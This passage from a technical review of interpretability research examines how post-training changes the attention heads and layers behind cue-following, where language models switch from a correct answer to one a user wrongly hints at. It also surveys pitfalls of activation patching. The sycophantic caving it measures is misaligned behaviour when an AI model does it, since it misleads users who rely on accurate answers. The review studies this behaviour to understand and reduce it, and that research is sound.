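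This is strong evidence that a little training can change which existing representations a model's answers depend on. It doesn't explain the drop in sensitivity in OLMo 2's official post-training. The run without added judgments, which used about 2% of the official data, did not reproduce that drop.

### Late changes that depend on early ones

In Laubrock's hybrids, early layers from the SFT checkpoint could change the answers of upper layers that had never been through SFT. Zhou studied the reverse case, asking whether post-trained upper layers still have their effect when they receive the base model's states. The experiment needs four runs. Write *U<sub>B</sub>* and *U<sub>D</sub>* for the states that the lower layers of the base model and its descendant produce, and *L<sub>B</sub>* and *L<sub>D</sub>* for their upper layers, from about 60% of depth. *Y* is the logit of the descendant's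 preferred token minus that of the base model's, at the first point where the two disagree:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B), \qquad C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

Here Δ<sub>B</sub> is the effect of switching to the descendant's upper layers when they receive the base model's states, and Δ<sub>D</sub> is the effect of the same switch when they receive the descendant's own states. If *C* is near zero, the switch has about the same effect with either set of states. If *C* is positive, the effect partly depends on how post-training changed the lower layers.

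Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the post-trained upper layers added an average of 0.76 logits when given the base model's states and 2.44 when given the post-trained model's states. The difference, *C*, was therefore 1.68, and it was positive in every pair. Switching to the post-trained upper layers also made the post-trained model's token the most likely one in 22% of cases with the base model's states and in 51% with the post-trained model's states.

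A large change in the upper layers does not have to depend on the lower ones. The upper layers of OpenMath2, a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, added 3.43 logits to the base model's states on mathematical prompts and 3.28 to its own. On a broader set of prompts, *C* ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tulu-3 model. The dependence grew during Tulu-3's post-training, with *C* at 0.46 after the first stage and 1.73 after the second, but one series isn't enough to determine what each kind of training contributes in general.

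These descendants differ in their data, training methods and much else, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two LoRA fine-tunes of the same base model learned to give identical responses in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One was trained on prompts that requested the format in ordinary language, and the other on prompts that used a made-up code such as "DAX". Both followed the request almost perfectly, but *C* was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 higher in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of runs. Zhou interprets this to mean that the base model's lower layers already represent a familiar instruction in a form that new upper layers can use, while a new code means nothing until the lower layers have learned it.

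That is plausible, but the absolute values complicate it. In Llama, *C* was between −3.8 and −6.2 with ordinary instructions, so the new upper layers worked far better with the base model's states than with their own. A negative value could mean that the lower and upper layers had learned overlapping changes, each making the other less necessary. The codes reliably shifted *C* towards dependence on the lower layers, but it was still negative in two of the three runs.

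A positive *C* also does not explain why the upper layers need their own model's states. In Zhou's experiment, the upper layers computed all their queries, keys and values from the states they received, rather than reusing keys and values the donor's weights had already computed, as in a cache swap. Changed lower layers can therefore alter both where the upper heads attend and what information they read there, and *C* combines the two effects.

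## Swapping attention patterns between training stages

Swapping only the attention patterns between two checkpoints separates changes in where heads attend from changes in what they read there. Gupta and colleagues did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the study in which two versions of Gemma-2-9B responded very differently to a wrong hint. They found heads that carry such hints to the answer, measured how the hints' influence changes during post-training, and then swapped attention patterns between two successive checkpoints.

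### Caving to a cue

A cue is text that points to one answer option without giving real evidence for it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give an example in a follow-up study, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. The question asks for the product of −8 and −4, and the options are (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. The cue is "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?"

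In an invented example, a model gives the correct option, C, a probability of 0.85 and a wrong option, B, a probability of 0.05. Adding a cue for B changes these to 0.35 and 0.60. The model has caved, because it switched from the correct option to the cued wrong one. The caving rate is how often a model makes this switch on questions it answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility is the rise in the probability of the cued option, here 0.55. If B had risen only to 0.30, the model would still have answered C, but its susceptibility would have been 0.25.

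Most of the tests used four types of cue from a benchmark that Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The cues are a suggested answer (as in the example), a fake earlier answer in the model's own turn, an irrelevant fact about an option (such as its first letter), and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label.

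To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues patched in head outputs from the uncued prompt at the last token and counted how many caved answers became correct again. They call a head a reader if its largest attention weight from this position is most often on the letter of the cued option, the "B" in the example. A writer is a head that restores many correct answers when patched but usually attends most to other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main writer is head 24 of layer 17.

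The label "reader" is only descriptive, because the letter "B" also appears in the list of options and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose B. Even on prompts with no cue, the readers in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 attended most to a given wrong letter on 22–47% of the items where the model chose that letter, compared with 4% of the items the model answered correctly.

### Shared heads

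Gupta and colleagues ranked heads by how many caved answers each one restored alone, then patched the top eight together on other caved answers. Across the four cue types combined, this restored 92% of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight restored at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test answers were also used to select the heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top eight restored only 44%.

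The researchers tested whether the four cue types depended on different heads within each set of eight. They selected heads using three cue types and patched them on the fourth. This restored 81–98% of the answers in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B, which is strong evidence that the cue types share heads.

The evidence that readers pass the cue to writers is much weaker. Only one of the nine heads listed as readers in the three models was among the top eight. The researchers tested the path between readers and writers only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three early readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were frozen. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10 answers, but only 3 when the writers' outputs were frozen. The writers evidently pass on information from many heads, including some that are not readers.

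### Copying the base model's weights

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, giving a post-trained model the base model's weights for them should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers. They then tested the models on items that had made a post-trained model cave, and measured the share of all cued prompts on which the model gave the cued answer. In Tulu-3's SFT checkpoint, this share was 80% before the copy and 81–82% after. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 100% before and 95–99% after. Copying key and value weights, tried only in Tulu-3, made no difference either.

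The likely reason is that the base model's heads can already follow cues when they receive suitable inputs. A copied head still computes its queries from the states that the post-trained model's other layers produce, so it behaves much like the head it replaced.

Copying layers in the other direction supports this. Putting the SFT checkpoint's layers 0 to 11 into the Llama base model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, and copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 57%. However, accuracy without a cue also rose from 3%, to 72% with layers 0 to 11 and to 22% with the MLPs alone, so the copied layers may mainly have helped the base model answer questions in chat format at all.

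*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports similar continuity in how models use information from their context. In two Qwen2.5 base models, at least seven of the eight most influential attention heads were still in the top eight after every kind of further training tested.

### Why comparisons in chat format mislead

Researchers usually test post-trained models in chat format, with the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Base models have had little or no training on these markers. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the two versions of each model in both formats, using only items that both versions answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the caving rates:

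| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, post-trained | Chat, base | Chat, post-trained | Items in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% | 207 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% | 31 |

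In chat format, post-training seems to have created cue-following in Llama and both Gemma models. But in plain text, their base versions followed the cue more often than the post-trained ones, although the difference in Gemma-2-2B was not significant. The increase in cue-following in OLMo-2 was no longer significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of letter probabilities.

Without a cue, four of the six base models answered 11–16% of the questions correctly in chat format, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their correct answers are therefore weak evidence that they processed the question properly.

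In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also ran base models in the chat format of their post-trained versions, but started the model's reply with "Answer:". With this start, the chat format neither created nor removed the effect of a user's claim. The base models in the other study may therefore have struggled with starting a reply in chat format rather than with the cue.

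Yao and colleagues also show why a lower caving rate does not necessarily mean that a cue has less influence. Post-training increased a model's typical logit lead for its own answer over the runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20, so a cue that moves the logits by the same amount as before changes fewer answers. The lower caving rates of post-trained models in plain text may partly reflect this larger lead. When Gupta and colleagues steered models towards higher confidence, however, caving fell in some settings and rose in others, so raising confidence is hard to use as a remedy.

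### Two hundred ordinary examples

A small amount of training was enough to make a base model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues. On items where Meta's own assistant had followed the cue, the fine-tuned models gave the cued answer 86–94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tulu-3's SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 coding examples had nearly the same effect (81–91%).

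The eight heads found in Meta's assistant also accounted for much of this new behaviour. Patching them restored 54–73% of the caved answers after training on conversations and 37–58% after training on code, while patching random heads restored at most 4%. Learning to act as an assistant can therefore make a model follow cues in chat format as a side effect.

However, the fine-tuned models were correct only 48–54% of the time without a cue, compared with 73% for the SFT checkpoint. The researchers also rounded the fine-tuned weights to lower precision before testing and did not measure the effect. In their follow-up study, such rounding changed the results of 48 of 51 checkpoints by more than a preset tolerance, though usually only slightly.

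Some of the effect appears without further training. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question. The base model gave in on 19 of 41 items when these exchanges were formatted as chat turns, and on none when the same text had no chat roles.

### Susceptibility before and after reinforcement learning

The pattern swap compares checkpoints from the last two stages of post-training. The first stage is preference training, done here with direct preference optimization (DPO). The second is reinforcement learning (RL), which in these models rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 comparisons between a DPO checkpoint and the final checkpoint trained from it, using Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models of several sizes. Susceptibility rose in 12 of them, and 11 of the increases were significant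 after correcting for the number of tests.

Susceptibility rose slightly, by between 0.009 and 0.116. For mild wordings of a suggested answer, it rose by about 0.075 in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. For the benchmark's own suggested answers, it rose by 0.042 in OLMo-2-7B and by a non-significant 0.009 in Tulu-3-8B.

The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose susceptibility did not change (−0.001). But reinforcement learning had changed this model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's, so the result is weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects large models in general.

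A loss of confidence does not seem to explain the rises. Gupta and colleagues found no reliable change in confidence on the uncued questions. Yao and colleagues found that the final stage did not change the lead Tulu-3-8B gave its own answer, and that it increased the lead OLMo-2-7B gave its own.

On other measures of sycophancy, the last stage has mixed effects. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested Tulu-3-8B on three benchmarks covering pushback, opinions and personal advice. The model's scores rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points from DPO to the final checkpoint. In OLMo 3, a later model, scores rose by 4.1 points for pushback and 11.7 for opinions, and fell by 1.1 for advice.

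### The pattern swap

To test whether changed attention explains the rise in susceptibility, Gupta and colleagues chose six layers just below the lowest reader head. These middle layers are 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B. The swap has four steps:

1. Run the same prompt through the DPO and RL checkpoints, and record the pattern of every head in these layers at every position.
2. Run the DPO checkpoint again with the RL checkpoint's patterns in the six layers. Everything else, including the values, the MLPs and the attention in other layers, comes from the DPO checkpoint's own computation.
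3. Measure how much of the difference in susceptibility the swap has moved.
4. Repeat the swap in the other direction, putting DPO patterns into the RL checkpoint.

*M* is the share of the difference in susceptibility between donor and recipient that the swap transfers. Like recovery in ordinary patching, it is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the recipient reaches the donor's susceptibility.

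On new questions with suggested-answer cues, *M* was 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu-3 and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2 for the two swap directions. The checkpoints still answered correctly without the cue, so the swap did not simply disrupt them. However, the test used only 57 and 54 items, and the difference in susceptibility between stages is small. If that difference was about 0.06 to 0.075, as in the researchers' other tests with these wordings, the swap changed susceptibility by roughly 0.04 to 0.05.

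### The failed control and the second set

Before running the swap, Gupta and colleagues set a rule that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set with no middle or reader layers. Tulu-3 failed this test. Two of the random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer, and moved 63–74% of the difference.

The researchers then tested layer 17 separately and drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, leaving out the middle, reader and writer layers. The table gives *M* for the two directions of each swap:

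| What the recipient takes from the donor | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Patterns in layer 17 | 0.68, 0.64 | No separate writer layer |
| Patterns in the middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88, 0.89 | No separate writer layer |
| Patterns in the three reader layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Patterns in 20 new random sets | All between −0.3 and 0.3 | All between −0.3 and 0.3 |
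| Queries in the middle layers | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys in the middle layers | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values in the middle layers | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

The new controls make it unlikely that changing attention in an arbitrary set of six layers would have the same effect. They do not fully make up for the failed test, because the researchers decided to leave out layer 17 after seeing its effect on the same items. The evidence points to a wider region in Tulu-3 than the six layers chosen in advance.

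The shares for the middle layers and layer 17 add up to well over 1, but swapping both gives a share of only about 0.9, so their effects must overlap. One plausible reason is that new patterns in the middle layers change the input to layer 17, and so change where its heads attend.

The swap also worked for two types of cue that the researchers had not used to find the heads. *M* was between 0.48 and 0.78 in three of the four combinations of model and cue. In the fourth, the training stages did not clearly differ, so the swap had no clear difference to transfer. One of the first two controls in Tulu-3 reached 0.47, which again broke a preset rule, but 45 of 48 controls in a larger set had absolute values below 0.3.

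The swaps of queries, keys and values suggest that training changed the content that heads read as well as where they attend. In OLMo-2, swapping queries had by far the largest effect. In Tulu-3, swapping in the donor's values produced about a third of the difference even when the recipient kept its own attention patterns, although the researchers had expected almost no effect.

### Matching attention to the cue

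A second experiment changed only the amount of attention on the cue. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the cue's attention weights by a factor λ and rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If a head gives the cue a total weight *a*, the new weight is

$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{\lambda a + 1 - a}$$

With λ = 1.3, a weight of 0.10 rises to about 0.13. For each checkpoint, the researchers chose the λ that brought its readers' attention to the cued letter closest to the other checkpoint's level. They made this choice on separate questions without looking at susceptibility. The table gives *M*, with the all-layer results from an earlier run on fewer items:

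| Where they scaled attention | Tulu-3 RL, towards DPO | Tulu-3 DPO, towards RL | OLMo-2 RL, towards DPO | OLMo-2 DPO, towards RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| Six middle layers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| All heads in the reader layers | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three reader heads only | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The researchers had required all four results in the first row to reach 0.6, but one did not. Scaling other layers closed at most 43% of the gap in reader attention, so this experiment has no fair control. The experiment may also be circular. The readers' attention partly reflects the answer the model is about to give, so matching that attention may partly match the answers themselves.

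Swapping the attention patterns of the reader heads alone had no useful effect in Tulu-3, even though their attention changed as intended. This is further evidence against the simple account that RL makes a model more susceptible by making its reader heads attend more to the cue.

Measurements of OLMo-2 without intervention also contradict that account. From DPO to RL, its readers' attention to the cued letter rose, but their total attention to the text of the cue fell slightly, by 0.009. In Tulu-3, that total rose by 0.024. Scaling attention to the cue can therefore reproduce the effect of RL in OLMo-2 even though RL made a different change. The pattern swap avoids this problem because it uses patterns that the other checkpoint produced.

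Attention to a cue also helps the model when the cue is right. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing this attention to a tenth of its normal strength in all layers removed 75% of the extra caving caused by a wrong cue and 76% of the accuracy gained from a correct one.

### Outside multiple choice

The heads play only a modest role when the model can answer freely. Gupta and colleagues asked trivia questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Patching the circuit's heads restored 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 4 of 56, only one more than the best random set. Patching the writers alone restored 10.

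The heads matter more when a user challenges an answer the model has already given. Patching them restored 75% of the abandoned answers in Gemma and 44% in Llama, below the preset requirement of 50% for Llama. The study lists 13 unmet requirements in all, including those for the Tulu-3 controls and the scaling test. The researchers kept the requirements in their own project log, which has no external timestamps.

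### Where the changed patterns come from

The swap is the most direct evidence so far that a difference in attention can explain a difference in behaviour between related models. The result holds in both directions and in two separately pretrained models. Laubrock's exchanges of states, by contrast, could not separate selection from later processing. But the swap explains only the small change at the last stage, from DPO to RL. Meta's assistant, which has the same base as Tulu-3, was less susceptible than the final Tulu-3-8B checkpoint by 0.15 to 0.16, at least twice that change. The study does not test whether attention explains this larger difference.

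*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same kind from Qwen3 models, whose prompts can end with an empty reasoning block to request an answer without reasoning. When the researchers patched single attention heads between the models before and after RL, the heads with the largest effects also attended strongly to that block. These effects could come from a change in where the heads attend or in what they read or write.

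Even a perfect pattern swap would not show that RL changed the query and key weights in layers 10 to 15. If RL changed only layers 0 to 9 of Tulu-3, the heads in those six later layers would receive different states and could attend differently, so swapping their patterns could still change susceptibility.

*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) examines a robot-control model that processes images and language. Training just one layer also changed attention in later layers whose weights were frozen.

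Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found the same dependence on upstream states within a single language model. They studied a head in an earlier Llama model with the same layer and head number as the main writer in Llama-3.1-8B. This head copies whichever answer option it attends to. Persuasive text changes how earlier layers represent the options, which redirects the head's attention to the wrong one. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the change in states alone redirected attention. When Sun and colleagues changed the states in those earlier layers but held the attention patterns of this head and similar ones fixed, the effect on the answer largely disappeared.

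Two other experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that training can work this way too. They subtracted the base model's average state at the last position in layer 12 from the SFT checkpoint's, then added the difference to the base model's state. With this addition, the base model gave the cued answer on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the SFT checkpoint. When they added a random vector instead, the base model gave the cued answer on 18%.

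In the follow-up study, the researchers trained two models to give the same answer with and without a cue. After training, the same heads still accounted for most of the remaining errors. With two of the four training methods, most of the improvement came from changes in earlier layers. Copying attention weights from one block of layers below the circuit into the original model reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while copying those from the layers above it reproduced at most 8%.

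Copying components between the DPO and RL checkpoints in a similar way would help locate the change. Researchers could give the DPO checkpoint the RL checkpoint's query and key weights in the six middle layers, without changing the incoming states. They could also give it the RL checkpoint's states at layer 10 and keep the DPO weights from there on. If only the second swap changed the attention patterns, the heads would be selecting different information because training had changed how earlier layers encode the prompt.

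## When a patching result misleads

A patch can leave the answer unchanged even though the patched part matters, or change the answer through a pathway the model never uses when it runs unpatched. Two models can also respond differently to the same patch for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study, which can make comparisons between them misleading.

### Compensation for a missing part

When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three Name Movers, the heads that copy the missing name, backup heads took over and the model's preference for the right name hardly fell. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how much each later layer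 added to the logit of the model's preferred token. Compensation was strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, which raised the preferred token's logit more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower that logit and now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

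Ranking heads by the damage their removal does can miss both the main heads and their backups, because the backups make up for the loss of the main heads and do little while the main heads are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three Name Movers along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

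To fix this, they measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank heads by how much that effect grows. A head with an effect of 0.02 the first time and 0.5 the second is probably a backup. One with an effect of 0.3 both times is important but not a backup. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The ranking evidently depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

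Some of what looks like repair after a removal may already be present before it. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 to the logit of "True" and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of whatever the early neuron adds. Removing the early neuron then lowers the logit by 3 instead of 4, although no other part has started compensating for it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such opposing parts counterweights. In four post-trained models, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They shifted these neurons by measured amounts and recorded how 81 later directions, such as single neurons, responded. Of these directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the shift, and 52 of the 68 pushed against the early neurons.

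Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. That conclusion may be too broad, because they selected the later directions by their links to words about truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit the rule.

Setting a neuron to zero is a poor way to compare models. Suppose a neuron in one model has the value 8 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, while a neuron in another model has the values 8 and −2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves it 133% of the way to its "false" value in the first model but only 80% of the way in the second. The first model may then seem to depend more on its neuron just because the intervention was proportionally larger. Giving the neuron its value from the matching false statement avoids this because it moves the neuron exactly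 100% of the way in both models.

Compensation also varies between model families. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A patch to one layer's output may therefore lose part of its effect in the next layer of a Llama model but not in GPT-2, where researchers developed many of these methods. Because the reversal develops during pretraining, it should distort comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version less than comparisons between model families.

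Self-repair can distort even those comparisons. If post-training strengthened a backup head but left the main head unchanged, removing the main head would do less damage in the post-trained model, and the main head would wrongly appear to have lost its role. Compressing a model can also trigger compensation, even when no head is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports this in Pythia-410M after researchers stored the weights of important heads at 4-bit precision. Comparing a compressed copy of one model with a full-precision copy of another could therefore confuse compensation with the effect of training.

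### Effects that appear only jointly

Heads can also depend on one another in ways that no single patch reveals. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies why code models sometimes write a placeholder such as "Your code here" instead of a solution. If the function above the task contains a placeholder, models nearly always copy it. The researchers took head outputs from a run where that function was finished, patched them into a run where it contained a placeholder, and measured how far the model moved back towards writing real code.

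Patching attention heads one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. One experiment tested 19 heads in each of three models, 16 that read the neighbouring function and 3 that affect the output. Patching all 19 together had 1.41 times the summed effect of the single patches in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 1.53 times in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 1.00 times in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Comparing the models by their single-head scores would therefore underestimate this circuit's effect in the two Qwen models and get it about right in DeepSeek.

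Adding up single-head effects can be much more misleading. Over all the heads in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the sum was −4.44, on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between the runs. When the researchers patched whole attention layers one at a time, the sum was 0.87. Patching several heads together needs its own control, because a larger set is more likely to include an important head. Zhang and colleagues blocked the 16 reading heads' attention to the neighbouring function, which removed 28–58% of the copying effect. Blocking it in sets of 16 random heads from the same layers removed at most 4%.

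### Patches that disrupt the model

A patch that only breaks a computation can look like a successful transfer. Suppose a model choosing among four options never picks the donor's answer when unpatched, but guesses at random when patched. It then picks the donor's answer 25% of the time, which looks like a gain of 25 points. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, got six false positives by comparing patched and unpatched runs this way. The corrected score is the rate of the donor's answer minus the average rate of the other wrong answers. Under random guessing both are 25%, so the score is zero. Real damage doesn't spread answers this evenly, but in the cases Mazaheri checked, the unevenness changed the score by at most about 1.5 points. Without the correction, a comparison between models would show the most transfer in whichever model breaks most easily.

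Patches built from real states can push a model outside its normal range, as random noise is known to do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three popular methods: patching along an average difference between two conditions, intervening through sparse autoencoders, and swapping states along a learned direction. With all three, the patched states differed more from natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other. This happened even with methods that changed behaviour as predicted, so a successful prediction does not show that the patched state is normal.

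Swaps between related models carry the same risk, which grows with the amount of training between the two checkpoints. If a patch works between early checkpoints but fails between later ones, a mechanism may seem to have moved when the recipient can simply no longer use the donor's states. This may have happened with Loos and Eberle's heavily trained German-speaking models. Compatibility checks like Laubrock's help rule this out.

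### Dormant pathways

Some methods look for where a model represents a particular variable by replacing only the part of a state that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed with a tiny network how such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the network never uses.

The network has three units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so nothing reads unit 1. The numbers below are an example of how this works:

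| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipient with the donor's units 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipient patched along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The donor and recipient differ by 4 in unit 1 and have the same value in unit 2. A patch along the diagonal must change both units equally, so it adds 2 to each. This gives unit 2 a value that no input produces, and the output becomes exactly the donor's. The result makes it look as if the network represents its input in units 1 and 2, although only unit 3 affects the output in normal use.

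Two checks expose the problem here. The first is to patch units 1 and 2 completely, which has no effect, as the third row shows. The second is to remove unit 1 from the direction, because no later computation uses it, and patch along what remains. Unit 2 is zero in both runs, so this patch has no effect either.

The same thing can happen in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from GPT-2 small in which patching along one direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP output increased it by 8%. Checking whether the patched state is unusually far from the original would not reliably catch such a case, because patching along one direction never changes the state by more than patching the whole output does.

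In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also argued that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. A direction can legitimately have a larger effect than the whole state. If the part along the direction raises a logit by 3 and the rest of the state lowers it by 2, patching the whole state raises it by only 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than the whole state at the same place. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not by itself show that a direction is an illusion.

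Researchers usually train these directions separately for each model. If training uncovers a dormant pathway in one model but not in another, they may report that only the first represents the variable at that place. In the code models, patching along the learned directions affected copying more than patching the full state did. When Zhang and colleagues used only directions made up of observed differences between runs, one direction recovered 26–68% of the copying effect. They treat the larger figures from the unrestricted directions as upper limits.

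### Patches close to the output

Patching the last layer's state at the final position always gives the donor's prediction, and after a patch in the layers just before it, few computations remain that could change the outcome.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied words with two meanings, such as "bank". They paired sentences that used a word in different senses and swapped states between them, one layer at a time, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the state. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 23–34% in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late layers. These figures are for swaps in one direction, and the other direction gave similar results.

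A state in the last layer can only affect the prediction made at its own position, so Scott and colleagues must have read the prediction from the position they patched. A high overlap in the late layers is then almost guaranteed, though they take it as causal evidence that late states determine the output. The rise in the middle layers is more informative, because many later layers could have undone the swap.

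Their main argument does not depend on the late swaps. They found that the angle between the states for a word's two senses shrinks in late layers, even as the predictions diverge most. Different predictions must come from different final states, so the angle is evidently a poor guide to how differently the model will behave.

If a researcher compared two models by patching only their late layers, both would seem to determine the answer there, regardless of any earlier differences. Similarly, patching late states at the final position from one checkpoint into another would transfer the donor's behaviour even if training had changed only how the model encodes the prompt. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing the depth at which an effect first appears or by patching earlier positions. They can also choose prompts for which a successful transfer should produce an answer that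 neither run gave, as in the tests of looped transformers, which makes a copied answer easy to recognize.

### Decoded information and answers

A patch can change what researchers decode from a model's states without changing the model's output. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, and asked which symbol matched the passage's language. The donor run used a passage in a different language and its own table. If the patch succeeds, the model should output the symbol that the recipient's table assigns to the donor's language.

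Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens to track the language inside the model. The lens applies an average linear map from a given layer to the last one, then ranks every word in the vocabulary as the unembedding would. Patching the full residual stream at layer 39 moved the donor's language up this ranking by 1.83 powers of ten, a factor of about 68. Patching only that layer's attention output, or only one of its heads, moved it almost as far, by 1.6 to 1.7 powers of ten.

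The patches had very different effects on the answer, but the lens showed little of that difference. The residual-stream patch made the model switch to the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs, the attention patch in 1 and the single-head patch in none. The two smaller patches still raised the score of the predicted answer relative to the other wrong answers by 0.35 to 0.44, compared with 2.56 for the residual-stream patch. The residual-stream patch's larger effect is not surprising, because it also replaces everything earlier layers have written.

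The decoded direction still contributes to the answer. When Mazaheri removed the direction for the donor's language from the patched residual stream, the rate of predicted answers fell by 19–46%. Removing a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. However, the size of a shift in the lens does not measure how much the decoded direction contributes.

A patch may move a probe's output equally in a base model and its post-trained version but change only the base model's answers. Post-training may have changed the readout, or the patch may have transferred only the part of the information that the probe detects and left out something the post-trained model also needs. Measuring the probe's output and the answers on the same prompts shows whether the patch changes one without the other. A second patch that is known to change the post-trained model's answers helps distinguish a changed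 readout from an incomplete transfer.

### Circuits that change with the data

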